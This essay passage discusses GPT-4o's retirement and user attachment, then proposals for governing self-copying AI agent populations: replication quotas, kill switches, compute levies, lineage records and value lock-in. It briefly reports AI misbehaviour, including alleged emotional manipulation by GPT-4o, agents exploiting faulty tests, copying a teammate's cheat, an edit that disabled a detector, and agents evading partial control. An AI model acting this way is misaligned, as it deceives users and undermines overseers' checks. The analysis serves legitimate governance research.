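People used GPT-4o mostly because it was the default. After August 2025 they had to choose it, and the following January 0.1% of users still did so each day. That share is the best available measure of the model's appeal. ChatGPT then had roughly 900 million weekly users, so 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people. Petitioners called the figure misleading because free users couldn't select GPT-4o and paying users had to keep switching back to it. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2%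 of those who could choose it.

Not all the users who wanted to keep GPT-4o chose it for its warmth. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that some campaigners had built their work around its particular outputs, and that others objected to losing the right to choose. Wu's analysis of 61,846 posts also found reasons beyond attachment, including doubts about whether the new models were adequate replacements. Critics see the attachment itself as a warning. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports the argument that GPT-4o pleased people so well that it led them to resist its retirement. How much the later models differed from GPT-4o is also uncertain. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares generations of GPT models, reports no known earlier published study that measured the campaigners' claims.

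GPT-4o's disposition probably raised its share of use, since the model returned only because users asked for it, and OpenAI says some of them preferred its conversational style and warmth. But the gain was small by January, and OpenAI hasn't published figures for the months between the model's return and then. We also don't know how many people stayed with ChatGPT because GPT-4o was available. OpenAI's decisions had much larger effects on the model's share. One replaced it as the default, and another removed it from ChatGPT while people still wanted it. OpenAI gave low use as a reason for removing it, but the company also faced lawsuits, including seven filed in November 2025, alleging that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions.

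The campaign may have had more influence on GPT-4o's successors. OpenAI says the feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. Suppose GPT-4o scored one point higher for warmth than the model that replaced it. Keeping GPT-4o at 0.1% of use would raise the average warmth across all use by 0.001 points. If the complaints led OpenAI to make the models that nearly everyone else used 0.05 points warmer, the average would rise about fifty times as much.

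## Proposals to control copying and its rewards

OpenAI could end most use of GPT-4o because it alone ran the model. Nobody has that power over a population of agents with many owners, so proposals for steering such a population try to change the conditions under which agents multiply. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose to control replication, treat model variants as genetic material, and reshape selection so that it works against deception and loss of control. Other proposals concern how faithfully agents pass on their values. Most of these proposals could work without deleting any agent, since unequal limits on growth are enough to change the population's makeup.

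### Who may copy

Central human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be "absolute and complete", according to a summary of that paper by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier paper on the ethics of evolving robots, describes how central control might work for physical machines. Robots would reproduce only in one or a few centres, where 3D printers and automated assembly would make the offspring. The operators could count the robots, limit how many they make each day, and test new ones before release. They could also halt reproduction with a kill switch, without destroying the robots already in use.

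A data centre could require a person's approval before starting each new copy of a software agent. A fixed daily quota of new copies for each type of agent would make growth linear instead of exponential, so a slower-growing type would keep a lasting share of the population. If the quota limited only the total number of new copies, customers could still use all of it on one type.

Anyone with the weights and enough chips can start a copy of a software agent without a factory, so complete control would have to cover every downloaded open-weight model and the hardware that can run it. Müller and colleagues insist that control be complete because partial control favours agents that evade it. Boudry supports a narrower measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

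Regulators would also need to know which systems to control. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" with five parts.

1. Can the system create new instances of itself without a person's involvement?
2. Do its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions?
3. Can rewriting, fine-tuning or merging change them?
4. Do rewards, test scores, engagement or sales favour some variants over others?
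5. Can the system reach browsers, cloud computers, robots or an organisation's internal processes?

The Darwin Gödel Machine would meet at least the conditions about persistence, change and selection. Rana and Singh would then attach conditions to release. Agents could not obtain cloud capacity or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers would have to show in advance that shutdown works in unfamiliar situations. They call for measurable thresholds but give no numbers. A regulator would still have to decide, for example, whether an agent that starts ten temporary helpers has reproduced.

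Ulrich, writing in the journal *AI and Ethics*, suggests thresholds modelled on R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects in a population with no immunity. An outbreak with an R0 below one dies out. This threshold works for diseases because infections end. If each copy of an agent runs for ten months and has an 8% chance of making a new copy each month, it leaves 0.8 copies on average, and the lineage shrinks. If nobody ever stops a copy, the number of these agents grows by an average of 8% a month without limit. Where every agent is kept running, the threshold would therefore have to limit the monthly rate of copying or the number of copies each agent may ever make.

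Existing rules mostly address matters other than copying. Citing the European Union's AI Act and a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rana and Singh describe current governance as focused on intended use, capability, transparency, oversight, security and monitoring after release. They consider all of this necessary but argue that it doesn't identify when a system becomes a population of lasting, modifiable agents. The AI Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves as a possible risk but doesn't limit copying. Companies restrict copying by outsiders when they keep weights private or attach licence terms to open models, but these measures don't limit how many copies a company runs of its own agent.

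### What earns compute

An authority that can't control every copy might still influence which agents get more compute, without deleting any of them. Harris suggests basing the allocation on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, so that agents gain nothing from misleading human judges. Harris adds that an upper bound on fitness may help, which in practice would limit how much compute a program's descendants can gain in one generation.

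Objective tests change which values gain share without weakening selection. Suppose each agent's compute grows each round in proportion to the number of tests it passes. An honest agent passes 80 out of 100, and an agent that exploits faulty tests passes 90. If they start with equal compute, the exploiting agent has 76% of the total after ten rounds, without having to deceive a person. Much of what people want from an agent, such as tact or good advice, also has no automatic test.

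Taxes and subsidies act on growth more directly. Bostrom discusses them as a response to uploads outsourcing their mental functions to specialized modules. A ban would lower productivity because outsourcing is often the most efficient way to work. A tax would confine outsourcing to the tasks where it brings the greatest returns, and the proceeds could support minds that keep their own interests. These minds could thrive without an advantage everywhere, as long as they had a large enough niche.

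The same method can hold two types' shares steady. Suppose A and B start with 1,000 copies each, as in the first example, and grow by 10% and 5% a month. In the first month, their operators would add 100 copies of A and 50 of B. If an authority took a quarter of the compute meant for A's new copies and gave it to B, each type would gain 75 copies. Both would grow by 7.5% a month for as long as the levy continued. Alternatively, the authority could cap A's growth at 5% a month.

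| Policy | Copies of A after 60 months | Copies of B after 60 months | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 304,482 | 18,679 | 5.8% |
| Cap of 5% a month | 18,679 | 18,679 | 50% |
| Levy on A, paid to B | 76,649 | 76,649 | 50% |

The cap reduces the total population to 12% of what it would have been, and the levy reduces it to 47%. The levy has a smaller effect because it moves compute from one type to the other, whereas the cap leaves compute unused.

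With these growth rates, the right rate for the levy is half of B's share, so it would be 25% when B makes up half the population and 10% when B makes up a fifth. The authority also has to measure growth accurately. If a small error left A growing by 8% and B by 7%, B's share would fall from 50% to 36% over sixty months.

It is harder to tell which agents hold which value. If B receives a subsidy, operators of A have a reason to make their agents look like B during inspections. An authority could avoid having to identify values by taxing any lineage that grows faster than average. But the tax would equally slow a type that was spreading because it was more honest or more useful.

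Bostrom also explains why people who care about a threatened type might not pay for it voluntarily. If a million people want it to survive, each can reason that one contribution makes almost no difference and spend the money on something else. The type then disappears, although all of them would have preferred a common fund. A compulsory levy solves this problem.

Limits on ownership would stop agents from reinvesting. Bostrom's list of policies includes restricting the property rights of some types of agent. In the earlier example of the saver and the spender, neither agent could turn its earnings into chips, so thrift would bring no advantage and both could keep running. But the companies that own the agents could still reinvest the profits, and those with the most profitable agents would expand fastest. Agents might also act through companies. In one of Ulrich's scenarios, trading bots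 operate through a limited company run by software, and Ulrich warns that such populations could gain legal leverage without general intelligence. A strict limit could also be wasteful if agents that own property enlarge the total, as Bostrom allows.

### How much agents vary

Another approach is to prevent agents with unwanted values from arising. Bostrom thinks advanced societies could almost eliminate accidental changes. They could encrypt an agent's control system so that any random change would ruin the copy, or compare each copy with the original several times before running it. New dispositions could still appear when agents combined modules, gained abilities, learned from experience or picked up ideas from one another, as in the experiments where agents adopted a teammate's cheat. To prevent this, a society might have to ban experiments and stop changing, which Bostrom regards as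 undesirable in itself.

A ban on new types also does not stop a fast-growing type that already exists. Bostrom assumes that some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they were uploaded, and would gladly give up leisure. Prevention would work only if these people disappeared from the population, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to achieve that. A policy of keeping every AI agent creates the same difficulty. Bostrom therefore gives prevention only a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values.

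Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models and reward models. These records help investigators find where a trait began, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive helped researchers find the edit that disabled a detector, but they don't reduce variation. Rana and Singh also want every variant to carry a signature that its developer can revoke. If revocation stops all copies, it eliminates or stores the variant. A milder form would withdraw only the right to make more copies. In a population that doubles every year, the variant's share would then halve each year while its existing copies kept running.

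### How faithfully agents pass on values

Accurate copying prevents a value from changing within a lineage, but one lineage can still outgrow another. In the first example, B's share fell to 0.4% in ten years even though every copy of B was perfect.

More accurate copying can change which type wins. Suppose A's copies multiply by 1.10 a month but 6% of them lose A's value, while B's multiply by 1.05 and only 1% lose B's value. The number of copies that keep A's value grows by 3.4% a month and the number that keep B's grows by almost 4%, so B gains on A. If engineers make copying perfect, the rates become 10% and 5%, and A eventually outnumbers B. Biologists call the advantage of types that tolerate copying errors "survival of the flattest", and Harris cites experiments that confirmed it in viruses.

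Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that advanced AI could preserve values for extremely long periods. They assume AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Writing preserves only part of what its writers thought, so readers of the Bible can't learn from it what its writers would have thought about a new technology. A stored digital mind could answer such questions. Error correction would protect it from small faults, and copies in many places would protect it from local disasters.

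An institution staffed by AIs would then have to keep following the stored values as its staff learned new things. It could often reset its AIs to a tested state, have less experienced systems supervise more experienced ones, and have several fresh copies of the original mind vote on difficult decisions. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of error, a majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 decisions. Voting gives much less protection when the same argument misleads every copy, so a very cautious institution might avoid such arguments and even halt progress in philosophy.

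The last step is defence. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and armed it. They are more confident about storage and defence than about aligning the AIs and preventing drift. They claim this is feasible but don't predict that anyone will do it.

Frequent resets fit poorly with a policy of keeping every agent, because each reset erases whatever the agent has learned or become since the last tested state. The institution could store the changed version, but running it alongside the original would bring back the variation the reset was meant to remove. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that resets and some kinds of testing would raise serious ethical problems if applied to human minds, and that AIs might matter morally too.

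Finnveden and colleagues suggest that values might mostly stop outcompeting one another if AIs could pursue every final goal equally well and other conditions were met, such as the end of major technological change. This wouldn't hold for agents that value growth itself and will destroy what others want to keep. The institution in their argument avoids this problem by using its dominance to prevent rivals from becoming strong.

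### Whether control has to be worldwide

Bostrom argues that only a single world authority could control evolution in the long run. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, including taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that people everywhere enforce.

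A smaller power can change selection inside its borders, but it then competes with powers that don't. Suppose two countries start with identical populations of 2,000 agents, and only one uses the levy on A. The country with the levy has 32% of the two countries' agents after five years and 11% after ten. B still makes up half of the agents in that country, but only about 6% of the combined population. Bostrom expects some powers to abandon such policies even earlier, because they can foresee that they will lose.

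Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers two alternatives to a world government. If states can verify one another's conduct and keep their promises, strong agreements might stop them from adopting practices they all dislike. A strong advantage for defence over attack might let each state ignore its rivals' growth. Defence would protect a state's agents, but their share of the world's agents could still shrink.

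Without any of the three safeguards, Assadi finds it hard to see how people could avoid a future shaped by competition that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi gives the spread of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but they won land from them because farming could feed larger populations. Anyone confident of avoiding such a future must be confident that at least one of the safeguards will exist. If each has a 50% chance of being absent, given that those before it are absent, the risk of such a future is at least 12.5%.

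### Concentrated power and values fixed too early

An institution that can stop an unwanted value from spreading can also stop any other value. Bostrom warns that with a singleton, "All the eggs are in one basket." When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, other states may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and successful neighbours may inspire reform. A bad singleton would face none of these corrections, and surveillance might make it permanent. Finnveden and colleagues expect surveillance to be easy for a dominant institution, because its loyal AIs could far outnumber everyone else.

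Control might also preserve the wrong mix of values. The levy in the example holds B's share at its level when the levy began, and the calculation doesn't show that this share is good. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that people should assume they have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so committing now to one vision would be a great mistake. He prefers a world in which many moral views can flourish and many futures remain open.

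Waiting is also risky, because competition may settle the outcome before anyone chooses it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from becoming permanent later. They suggest institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. MacAskill's list of ways to keep options open includes explicitly temporary commitments. For example, a levy could expire after five years unless voters renewed it.

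Keeping every agent makes temporary control less risky, because a later authority can still expand a type that has become rare. If B had fallen to 5.8% after sixty months of free competition, a policy that gave B 10% growth and A 5% would return the two types to equal shares in another sixty months. Such a reversal would require an authority that people could still persuade to change its policy.
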